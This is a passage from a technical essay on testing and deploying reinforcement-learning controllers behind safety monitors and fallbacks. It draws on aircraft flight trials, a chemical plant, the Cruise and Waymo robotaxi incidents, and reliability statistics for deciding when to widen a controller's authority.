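Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips intervened. The agents may have behaved well throughout, or the trips may have caught some mistakes before the pilots had to act.

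The flights show that a team can test an unproven learned controller in violent manoeuvres, close to another piloted aircraft, without accepting much more risk than usual. This is evidence mostly about the protection around the agents, and much less about whether anyone should approve an agent for service.

The software kept changing during the 21 flights, so they don't form a test record for any single controller, and the last version may have flown only once or twice. The safety pilot was also part of the protection, and an uncrewed combat aircraft won't have one. In a version of the article for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Kohler quotes a director there who places the X-62A between digital testing and uncrewed flights, which serve as the final validation. Limits on the aircraft's motion can keep it flyable, but they can't detect when an agent has chosen the wrong target or misunderstood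 its orders.

More recent work on the X-62A has kept the pilot on board. The Aviationist describes tests, announced by Lockheed Martin in February 2026, of an agent that tries to evade missiles. It was the first Lockheed Martin agent to control the aircraft directly. Test Pilot School students helped define the scenario, which required split-second decisions near the edge of the X-62A's flight envelope. The agent trained on billions of simulated missions within hours, then was tested in a detailed F-16 simulator before it flew. The flights covered more than 100 test points.

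The engineers could correct the agent, test the new version and load it onto the aircraft within hours. This makes it easier to fix a fault while everyone still remembers it, but leaves less time to review data and recheck the retrained agent between steps. The project addressed part of this problem by trying out monitoring software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Lockheed Martin says the agent transferred well from simulation to flight. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team flew and retrained the agent many times or just once. If it was many times, the 100 test points are spread over several versions of the agent.

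### The Gripen E

In 2025, Saab tested a learned agent in a Gripen E, a production fighter rather than an aircraft built for experiments. The German company Helsing trained the agent, Centaur, by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Saab (2025) described three flights, the first on 28 May, in which Centaur was given control of the aircraft for complex manoeuvres in long-range combat. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* adds that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea up to 3 June, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency, and that a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

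The accounts differ on how much authority the agent had. Defence Industry Europe reports that Centaur issued "fire commands". Saab says it cued the pilot to fire, which leaves the decision with the pilot. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reports that the first two flights were in a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. If so, Centaur would have been an advisory system.

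Saab is more likely to be right about its own aircraft. Shephard Media may have misread a distinction between simulated and real opponents, because Breaking Defense reports that the third flight was against a real Gripen D, which Centaur tracked using sensor data. The disagreement shows why anyone describing a live trial needs to state exactly which commands reached the aircraft without a person's approval.

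Long-range combat is a less demanding first trial than a dogfight. Two aircraft 50 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second have more than 80 seconds before they meet, so a pilot has time to see what the agent is doing and overrule it. The agent also needs fewer abrupt manoeuvres. But its mistakes are more likely to be tactical, such as turning too late or cueing a shot at the wrong moment, and a system that monitors speed and g-force would miss such errors. Three flights are enough to show that the agent works with the aircraft's real sensors and controls, but too few to measure how often it makes tactical mistakes.

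### Learning from scratch on a passenger jet

The agents on the two fighters learned in simulation, but other projects have let the controller adapt in flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes an adaptive system on the X-62A that corrects an existing flight controller in real time, but it gives few details of the flights. There is a much fuller record of tests on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research.

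Researchers from Delft and the German Aerospace Center flew a reinforcement-learning controller on it that had no previous training and no model of the aircraft. It isn't a neural network, and its parameters are few enough for engineers to inspect. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, explain how it works. For the first 20 seconds or so, the controller moves a control surface in a fixed pattern and fits a simple model to the response:

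$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta\delta_t.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change in the aircraft's measured state over one time step, $\Delta\delta$ is the change in the control surface's angle, $F$ describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and $G$ describes the effect of the control surface. The controller then estimates the future penalty for tracking errors and control movements, and repeatedly chooses the movement that minimizes it. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

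The controller had authority over the inner loop, but the team limited the risk. In each trial, the controller controlled only pitch or only roll, for roughly 100 seconds, at 2,000 to 3,650 metres. A computer issued the commands, so a pilot's stick movements could not complicate the result. The team tested the learning stages separately before flying the complete controller.

The fallback was the aircraft's original controls. In *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain that the experimental system moves the control surfaces through the autopilot's servo motors, while the pilots' controls stay mechanically linked to the same surfaces. Disengaging the servos should therefore leave the pilots flying an ordinary Citation. Staff from Delft oversaw piloting and safety. Engineers on board used one laptop to engage, adjust and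 disengage the controller, and another to watch its internal values live.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list all 36 trials, including seven that they marked as failures:

| Campaign | Trials | Failures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | First flights; learning stopped before the final test of each trial |
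| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Learning continued throughout, from the third trial onwards |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | In six trials, the pilots moved the flaps or landing gear during learning |

Two of the November failures happened because the model had the wrong sign for $G$. Suppose the pitch rate is 1 degree per second too low, and each degree of elevator movement changes it by −0.5 degrees per second, but the model uses +0.5. The controller moves the elevator by +2 degrees to close the gap. The pitch rate instead falls by another 1 degree per second, which doubles the gap. In flight, the controller at first pushed the aircraft the wrong way and took it out of its normal flight condition.

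Engineers knew the right sign beforehand, because lowering the elevator always pushes the nose down. A simple abort criterion that checked for the wrong sign would probably have stopped both trials before the controller took over.

The roll trials show why it helps to change one thing at a time. In November, the fixed pattern of aileron movements tipped the aircraft away from level flight before learning had finished. In August, the team used a more symmetrical pattern and shortened the learning phases. The new pattern kept the aircraft level, but the next roll trial failed because the controller had too little time to learn. That flight might have succeeded with the new pattern and the old timing.

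After that the team let the controller learn throughout each trial, and only two of the remaining trials failed. In both, the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them. Extending them to 15 degrees and back caused no failure in three attempts. Because the team tried the smaller change first, these trials provide useful evidence of where the controller's limits lie.

Despite the improvement, the estimates of $G$ still varied a lot, and continuous learning apparently compensated. A team that looked only at whether each trial passed would have missed the variation. The pass criteria were also fairly loose, as the very first trial passed with an oscillating response and a later roll trial also oscillated but failed.

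Konatala and colleagues had planned hardware-in-the-loop simulations before the flights, but they couldn't connect the aircraft model to the flight software. Instead, they tested the real equipment on the ground, where the aircraft doesn't respond to its control surfaces. It is unclear whether the simulations would have revealed the wrong sign, because sensor noise may have caused it and the researchers also lacked accurate models of the sensors.

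The controller flew for about an hour in total. The researchers left turbulence, engine failures and handling qualities for later, although recovering from damage is the main reason for wanting such a controller. They published their failures in enough detail for other teams to learn from them, which the public accounts of the fighter trials do not do.

### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

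In a chemical plant, operators and automatic protection take the place of a test pilot, and the process is usually slow enough for both to act. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller ran part of a plant belonging to the Japanese materials company JSR for 35 consecutive days (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa, an automation company, developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

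The plant was a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from a substance with a similar boiling point. The liquid must stay at a suitable level or product quality falls, but too much steam wastes energy. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic controllers couldn't manage this, so operators set the valves by hand. According to Yokogawa, the learned controller took over two valves in the heating system. It set their positions directly but controlled nothing else in the plant.

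Yokogawa and JSR started work in August 2020 and went through these steps:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller on it.
2. They ran the controller on past operating data, to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
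4. They connected it to the plant's main control system, kept the existing safety functions, and planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.
5. They let it control the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 840 hours.

In the third step, the operators provided judgement that a simulator can't. Nobody had an equation for the right valve setting, but people who had set the valves for years could recognise a bad one. However, they might reject a better method because it is unfamiliar.

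Aborting the trial relied on both equipment and operators. The plant kept its emergency shutdown systems and its *interlocks*, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. If the controller failed less severely, the operators could presumably go back to setting the valves by hand.

During the 35 days, the operators had to do little more than watch, and the column made products good enough to ship. Yokogawa also reports energy savings from better use of waste heat, but only in general terms. A comparison with a similar period under manual control would be more convincing. The trial took place entirely in winter, so it did not include summer heat.

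The two companies then extended the trial. The controller ran the column for almost a year before the plant formally adopted it, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI*. By then JSR's synthetic-rubber business had become ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) announced the adoption in March, and the company's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as part of normal operation. The longer run was a better basis for adoption than the first 35 days, mainly because it covered nearly every season.

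Yokogawa also sells versions that give the software less control. In one, the software suggests target values to an operator, and in another it sends targets to a conventional controller that works the valves. Where conventional control already works, either would be an easier first trial. JSR had no conventional controller to send targets to, so in that trial the software worked the valves directly.

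Yokogawa lists relieving experienced operators of working those valves around the clock as a safety benefit. Those operators would also have to take over if the controller malfunctioned, and they get less practice the better it works.

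## How the fallback itself can fail

A fallback that relies on people who are out of practice gets weaker although nothing has broken. This kind of decline is easy to miss, since a fallback spends most of its life idle. When it finally acts, it has to meet five conditions:

- The monitor detects the danger in time.
- The backup can recover the plant in its present state.
- No single fault has disabled both the learned controller and the fallback.
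- Changing controllers does no harm.
- The "safe state" that the backup aims for is safe in that place and at that moment.

### A monitor with bad data

Suppose the learned altitude hold is taking an aircraft down to 900 metres when the altimeter freezes at 1,000. The network keeps descending at 3.5 metres per second because the reading never reaches 900. The monitor should switch to the backup at 800 metres, but it reads the same altimeter. The aircraft therefore passes through 800 metres without an alarm, 57 seconds after the altimeter freezes. The four-gain backup also uses that altimeter, so switching to it wouldn't help.

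Hobbs and colleagues list two simple software checks: that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal, and that incoming values fall within a reasonable range. The frozen altimeter could pass both. To catch it, the monitor needs a second source of information, such as the climb rate that speed and pitch angle imply. It can compare the two over the last $T$ seconds:

$$e = \big[h_{\text{alt}}(t) - h_{\text{alt}}(t-T)\big] - \int_{t-T}^{t}(U_0\theta - w)\,ds.$$

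When the altimeter freezes, the disagreement $e$ reaches 35 metres in ten seconds. The interval $T$ has to stay short because, at 100 metres per second, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees adds about 10 metres of false disagreement every minute.

When two height instruments disagree, the monitor needs a third independent measurement to identify the faulty one. If it has only two, its response must be safe whichever is wrong, such as levelling the aircraft by its pitch angle and alerting the pilot.

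Bad data can make the recovery dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed inertial navigation system could cause the F-16's ground-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The recovery must therefore not activate after such a failure, but the pilot then needs a warning that the protection is unavailable.

### Interventions that nobody needed

Engineers can make a monitor react earlier by lowering its threshold, but this causes more false alarms. How many they can accept depends on the plant. Hobbs and colleagues compare the F-16 with a lift whose doors must not close on anyone. Lift doors that reopen unnecessarily are a small nuisance, and passengers can take the stairs. In the F-16, however, an unnecessary pull-up interrupts a mission, and pilots may respond by turning the system off.

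A more sensitive monitor can be less safe overall if operators find it a nuisance and switch it off. If a monitor catches 98% of dangers but is off a fifth of the time, it prevents about 78% of accidents, fewer than a monitor that catches 90% and stays on. That figure is probably optimistic, because operators tend to switch the monitor off during demanding work, when they most need the protection.

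False alarms are a bigger problem when real dangers are rare. If a real danger arises once in 10,000 hours and a false alarm once in 500, then 20 of every 21 interventions are unnecessary. Operators could reasonably conclude from experience that the system is usually wrong.

Engineers can find unnecessary interventions by simulating what the learned controller would have done next from the recorded state at each intervention. They should also record when operators switch the system off. Improving the data is often better than changing the threshold, since it can reduce false alarms without missing more dangers. The requirements for the F-16's system, for instance, include terrain data accurate enough to avoid nuisance activations.

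### A backup designed for an undamaged plant

A safety guarantee no longer holds once the plant departs significantly from the model behind it. Damage can cause such a departure in an instant. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed $V$ loses a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the dive angle and $n$ the load factor. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g recovery takes about 134 metres. If damage limits the aircraft to 3 g, it takes 264 metres, so a monitor that still assumes 5 g will act 130 metres too late.

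A good learned controller can hide damage to an aircraft. If half the tail jams, a network may compensate so well that altitude and speed look normal until the monitor switches to a backup that doesn't compensate. The F-15 team kept its simulated tail failures mild largely for this reason.

The controller's commands reveal more than the flight path does. A controller that suddenly needs twice the usual elevator movement for the same turn is probably compensating for something. The monitor can also compare the aircraft's response to each command with the model's prediction. If the gap grows, the monitor should allow for a weaker recovery by switching to the fallback earlier or keeping the aircraft well away from the ground. A gentle test pull at a safe height would show whether the tail still responds, but not whether the aircraft can still pull 5 g.

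### One fault in both controllers

Engineers often protect against a broken component by adding a second copy, but two copies of the same software will make the same mistake. The X-15's duplicate gain changers had this weakness. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) explains that in nuclear plants with digital controls, the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the copies differently.

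Even if the fallback runs different software, it can fail at the same time as the learned controller if both depend on the same sensor, power supply or computer. They may also share a simulator. If engineers use one simulator both to train the network and to calculate the monitor's recoverable set, and the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the network will learn to brake too late and the monitor will allow it. Basing the monitor on braking distances measured on the real vehicle would avoid this shared error.

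Engineers can look for shared dependencies by listing everything each controller needs and comparing the lists. They can then disconnect each shared item in a ground test and see what still works. Some shared dependencies will remain. For example, if the elevator jams, every controller that needs it will fail.

### Changing controllers

If the network is holding the elevator at −3 degrees and the backup's command is +1, switching to the backup makes the elevator jump by 4 degrees. The jump can be larger if the backup adds up past errors, as many conventional controllers do to remove a small, steady offset. While disconnected, the backup may keep adding up an error it cannot correct. With a gain of 0.002 degrees per metre-second, a 5-metre offset lasting ten minutes would produce 6 degrees of unwanted elevator deflection.

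Engineers can predict the jump in command at switchover by recording the difference between the network's command and the backup's while the network is in control. The usual remedy is to keep resetting the backup's internal state so that its command matches the network's, then let it move to its own command over a short time after the switch. This gradual change uses some of the time available for recovery, so the monitor has to switch a little earlier.

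Instability is a more serious risk of rapid switching than wear or a rough ride. Two controllers that are each stable alone can make a plant unstable if the monitor alternates between them at the wrong moments. Requiring a larger safety margin to return control to the network than to take it away, as the simulated rover did, prevents most of this switching. A persistent fault can still cause repeated switching, so the monitor should count the switches and, after perhaps three in a minute, keep the backup in control until a person has investigated. Any minimum time between switches should apply only to returning control to the network.

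A human operator takes longer to assume control than a backup controller does. After months of watching a system work, the operator has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and remember the right response. Taking 30 seconds to do this may be fine for a distillation column but is far too slow for an aircraft near the ground. Unannounced simulator drills can reveal a decline in operators' skills, provided they measure the time to the first *correct* action. Regular periods of manual control help, as does a display that shows which controller is active and what it is doing. An automatic backup that steadies the plant for the first half minute probably helps most.

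### Cruise: moving when the car should have stayed

Designers of automated vehicles use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. The name is misleading because the risk doesn't have to be minimal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

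On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent, which, together with Koopman's analysis, gives this sequence:

| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly records a side impact |
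| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between staying still and pulling over based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It took the collision for a side impact, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

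The fallback failed because its intended safe state was not safe at that moment. Clearing the lane is often sensible after a minor collision, but not with a person under the car. There was also a common-cause failure, because the software that chose the manoeuvre relied on the tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The wheel sensors, which didn't depend on that tracking, cut short a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet.

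More driving would have been a slow way to discover the problem, and it would have been better to ask in advance when pulling over could hurt someone. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fleet had about a 5% to 40% chance of encountering one in the roughly five million miles it had driven.

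Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. Koopman recommends a broader rule that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the opposite design.

### Waymo: waiting when the cars should have moved

Two years later, waiting for remote staff caused problems of its own. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., requests began to come in faster than staff could answer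 them.

Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold.

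This was mainly a common-cause failure. A single power cut made many cars uncertain at once, and they all depended on the same group of people. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge also slowed responses on the hotline, which should have been a second line of defence. The outage also hit cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, which could have cut the cars off from remote help entirely, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Pausing at a junction for ten seconds does little harm, but the delays made this safe state unsafe because a car that stays there for half an hour can block an ambulance.

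Waymo says the confirmation checks, which it introduced as a precaution early in its deployment, had worked in smaller outages, but that was weak evidence that they would work in a large one. Suppose ten workers can each answer two requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 30, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the newest will wait ten minutes. These figures are illustrative, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car. An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, because it would suggest that most requests are unnecessary. A company can also simulate the whole fleet asking for help at once.

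Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars there send requests less often. The legal scholar Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to answer requests from particular cars first. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

"Always clear the lane" and "always wait for a person" would each have been wrong in at least one of the two cases. Each request for help needs a time limit and a default action for when nobody answers. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, the default should be to stay still and call the emergency services. At a dark traffic light, the default could be to treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if the way is clear, or otherwise to wait outside it and leave room for emergency vehicles.

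### Whether a good backup makes the network unnecessary

The usual defense of a backup is that it only has to preserve safety and can perform badly in every other way. This responds to the objection that a backup good enough to trust could run the plant itself, while a poor one gives false comfort. The defense holds for the F-16's automatic pull-up, which can save the aircraft but can't fly a mission. Hobbs and colleagues call such a backup a *recovery controller*, and one that can finish the job a *reversionary controller*.

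The reply is weaker for a reversionary controller such as the microgrid's, where the network is worth using only if it responds faster. The warning about false comfort is also fair, as the Cruise crash shows. A limited backup can still be useful, but only if engineers know its limits and keep the learned controller within them.

The reply largely fails for a plant with no *passive safe state*, meaning a state in which it stays safe without further control. A shut-down fission reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. An unstable aircraft needs constant correction. In a simplified model, its pitch error $x$ follows

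$$\dot x = ax + u, \qquad |u| \le u_{\max},$$

where $u$ is the effect of the tail. No controller can recover the aircraft once $|x|$ reaches $u_{\max}/a$, because the error then grows at least as fast as the tail can reduce it. If an error doubles every quarter of a second, $a$ is about 2.8 per second. With a tail that can correct 20 degrees per second, the limit is 7.2 degrees. Starting from a 1-degree error, the aircraft passes that limit after 0.7 seconds without control, or after 0.2 seconds if the learned controller pushes as hard as it can the wrong way.

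The backup for such an aircraft has to take over almost instantly, keep the aircraft stable at every speed and height on the way to a runway, and land it, which requires most of a complete flight controller. It is better to keep the network in the outer loop, so that the fallback never has to take over stabilisation. But the network then can't help to stabilise a damaged aircraft, which the F-15's network was meant to do.

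## Deciding when to widen authority and what to do after an update

As a network running behind a fallback accumulates trouble-free hours, its operators will want to give it more authority. Those hours are weaker evidence of safety than most people expect, and an update to the network can make many of them irrelevant.

### What trouble-free operation proves

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of getting through $n$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely:

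$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Running for 300 hours without a failure shows that the controller fails less than about once in 100 hours. To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, it would have to run for about three billion hours without failing.

The X-62A's dogfight programme made 21 flights. By the same reasoning, even if all of them had been trouble-free, the chance of failure could still be about 13% per flight. Even this figure assumes the same software on every flight, but the software changed during the programme.

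Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the approach work, because the frequent faults show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure record of one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a less extreme example from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean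 time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the updated estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies for the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the controller has a 91% chance of running failure-free for the next 100 hours, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 and a 9% chance for the next 10,000. Civil aviation avoids this problem by not requiring a numerical demonstration of reliability for software. Regulators instead check that developers followed good practice, which is harder to do for a neural network because much of that practice concerns tracing code to requirements.

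### How a fallback changes the sum

With a fallback, an accident requires two things to go wrong. Suppose the learned controller needs rescue once per 100 hours and the rescue fails once in 100,000 demands. The accident rate is then

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \text{one in 10 million per hour}.$$

Showing the first figure takes about 300 hours, but showing the second takes about 300,000 demands without a failed rescue, which would take 30 million hours to collect in service. Engineers therefore have to stage nearly all the demands in simulators or on test rigs, and the quality of the result depends on how closely the staged demands resemble real ones.

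One failure in 100,000 demands is also an ambitious claim. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance at the time never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000. At that limit, the example gives one accident per million hours.

The multiplication also assumes that whatever upset the learned controller has left the backup unharmed. If 1% of demands come from a shared cause that disables both, such as the frozen altimeter in the previous section, the accident rate is about

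$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \text{one in 10,000 per hour}.$$

That is a thousand times worse, and improving the backup's own reliability would make almost no difference.

Shared failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years and most likely never see it. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same probably holds for a network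 and its backup, since a violent gust near the ground is difficult for both.

A modest number of tests can still reveal a shared cause of failure. If such a cause makes 1% of rescues fail, 300 realistic demands have a 95% chance of revealing it. But the demands have to involve the real sensors, power supplies and computers, because a simulator includes only the shared causes that somebody thought to model.

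### Getting more from limited data

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines a record of failure-free operation with what engineers knew beforehand. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can really justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, need only the prior confidence $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault, and they assume the worst case for everything else.

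Suppose a faulty system would have had a chance $x$ of surviving the operation so far, and the next period is $k$ times as long. The chance of getting through that period safely is at least

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

The worst case is a fault just rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to appear soon. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence engineers need:

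| Length of next period, relative to the past | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in no accident | For 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 72% | 93% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 93% | 99% |

An observer with no prior opinion could give a second failure-free period only a 50% chance, while one who starts out 82% confident that the system has no faults can give it 95%. The improvement comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be very confident that a system relying heavily on machine learning has no faults. They find the claim more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment. They also show how to start from the weaker claim that the failure rate is below some small bound. In that case, however, a failure-free record can never show that the system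 is better than the bound.

By a standard calculation, showing that a driverless car kills no more people per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. Bishop and colleagues report that this method could reduce that distance to 69 million miles, but only with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than the target. Engineers have been badly wrong about expensive systems before; the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that costly analyses used to justify authorising operation are often wrong.

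Estimates from rare-event simulation, such as the importance sampling described earlier, depend on the simulator being right about how often dangerous conditions occur and how the plant responds. Suppose the simulator gives a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, but there is a 1% chance that it leaves out something important and the real rate is one in 100,000. That possibility alone adds one in 10 million per hour to the expected failure rate, 100 times the simulated figure. More simulation runs wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, but measurements on the real plant might.

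Engineers can also count interventions and near misses, which are much more common than accidents. This assumes that the counts rise and fall with the accident rate, but they may not. An oversensitive monitor intervenes often even when the plant is safe, and a monitor that misses dangers records few interventions, which can make an unsafe plant look safe.

According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), each log entry should include the monitor's decision, the software version, the operating conditions and enough sensor data to judge later whether the decision was right. Engineers can usually check a decision to allow a command by looking at what happened next. When the monitor intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, since a safe stop doesn't show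 that braking was necessary.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four errors without distinguishing the two types, so all four could be harmless false alarms or missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their method treats the decisions as independent, which is only roughly true of a monitor that checks the same manoeuvre many times a second.

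### A rule for widening authority

These methods can support a decision about the next period of operation, but none can show in advance that a learned controller will be safe for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aircraft certification already works this way in effect. Regulators need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months then helps justify the next six with more aircraft.

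The fallback arithmetic gives a way to choose the length of each step. If the network needs rescue at most $r$ times per hour and a fraction $f$ of rescues fail, the chance of an accident in $T$ hours is roughly

$$T \times r \times f.$$

Suppose the learned altitude hold has flown 300 hours without needing rescue, so its rescue rate is taken to be below one per 100 hours. Suppose also that 3,000 staged rescues have all succeeded, so $f$ is taken to be below one in 1,000. The risk of a failed rescue in another 300 hours is then at most about 0.3%. A team that will accept only 0.1% can fly 100 hours instead, or first stage 6,000 more rescues without a failure.

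A complete rule for the altitude hold might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, and another plant would need its own:

| Measure | Widen by one step if | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues by the fallback | None in 300 hours, or no more than one in 475 | Four or more in a block of 100 hours |
| Failed or late rescues | None, including in staged tests at the new limits | There is even one, in which case withdraw all authority |
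| Near misses | The aircraft never used more than half its height allowance | It used more than three-quarters |
| Interventions | Engineers have explained every one | One remains unexplained after a week |
| Simulator's one-step prediction errors | They stayed within the range used in training and stress tests | They move outside it |
| Operating conditions | The record includes the conditions planned for the next step | The aircraft leaves the approved conditions |

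Both figures for widening in the first row correspond to a 95% upper bound of one rescue per 100 hours. If that were the true rate, four or more rescues would occur in a given 100-hour block only about 2% of the time, so the trigger should rarely fire by chance. A good controller can still fail to qualify. One that needs rescue once in 1,000 hours has only a 74% chance of getting through its first 300 hours without a rescue. All the hours on the same version have to count, because a poor controller would eventually qualify if the team restarted the clock after each rescue.

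Reducing the controller's authority should be easier than widening it. The operator on duty can reduce it immediately on one trigger, while restoring it requires an explanation and the full set of evidence. Otherwise, the people responsible for the schedule will argue about a threshold while the controller keeps its authority.

A clean record at one level of authority also says little about the next, because the worst permitted command is now more dangerous. Raising the altitude hold's limit from 2 to 4 degrees of pitch doubles the worst descent to about 7 metres per second. With the earlier allowance of 100 metres, a pilot who takes ten seconds to react and a recovery that loses 20 metres, the abort line moves from 45 metres below the selected height to

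$$100 - (10 \times 7) - 20 = 10 \text{ m}.$$

Light turbulence might push the aircraft across that line, and the steeper descent would probably lengthen the recovery. The team needs a faster fallback before more clean hours. An automatic switch that reacts in two seconds would allow an abort line 66 metres down.

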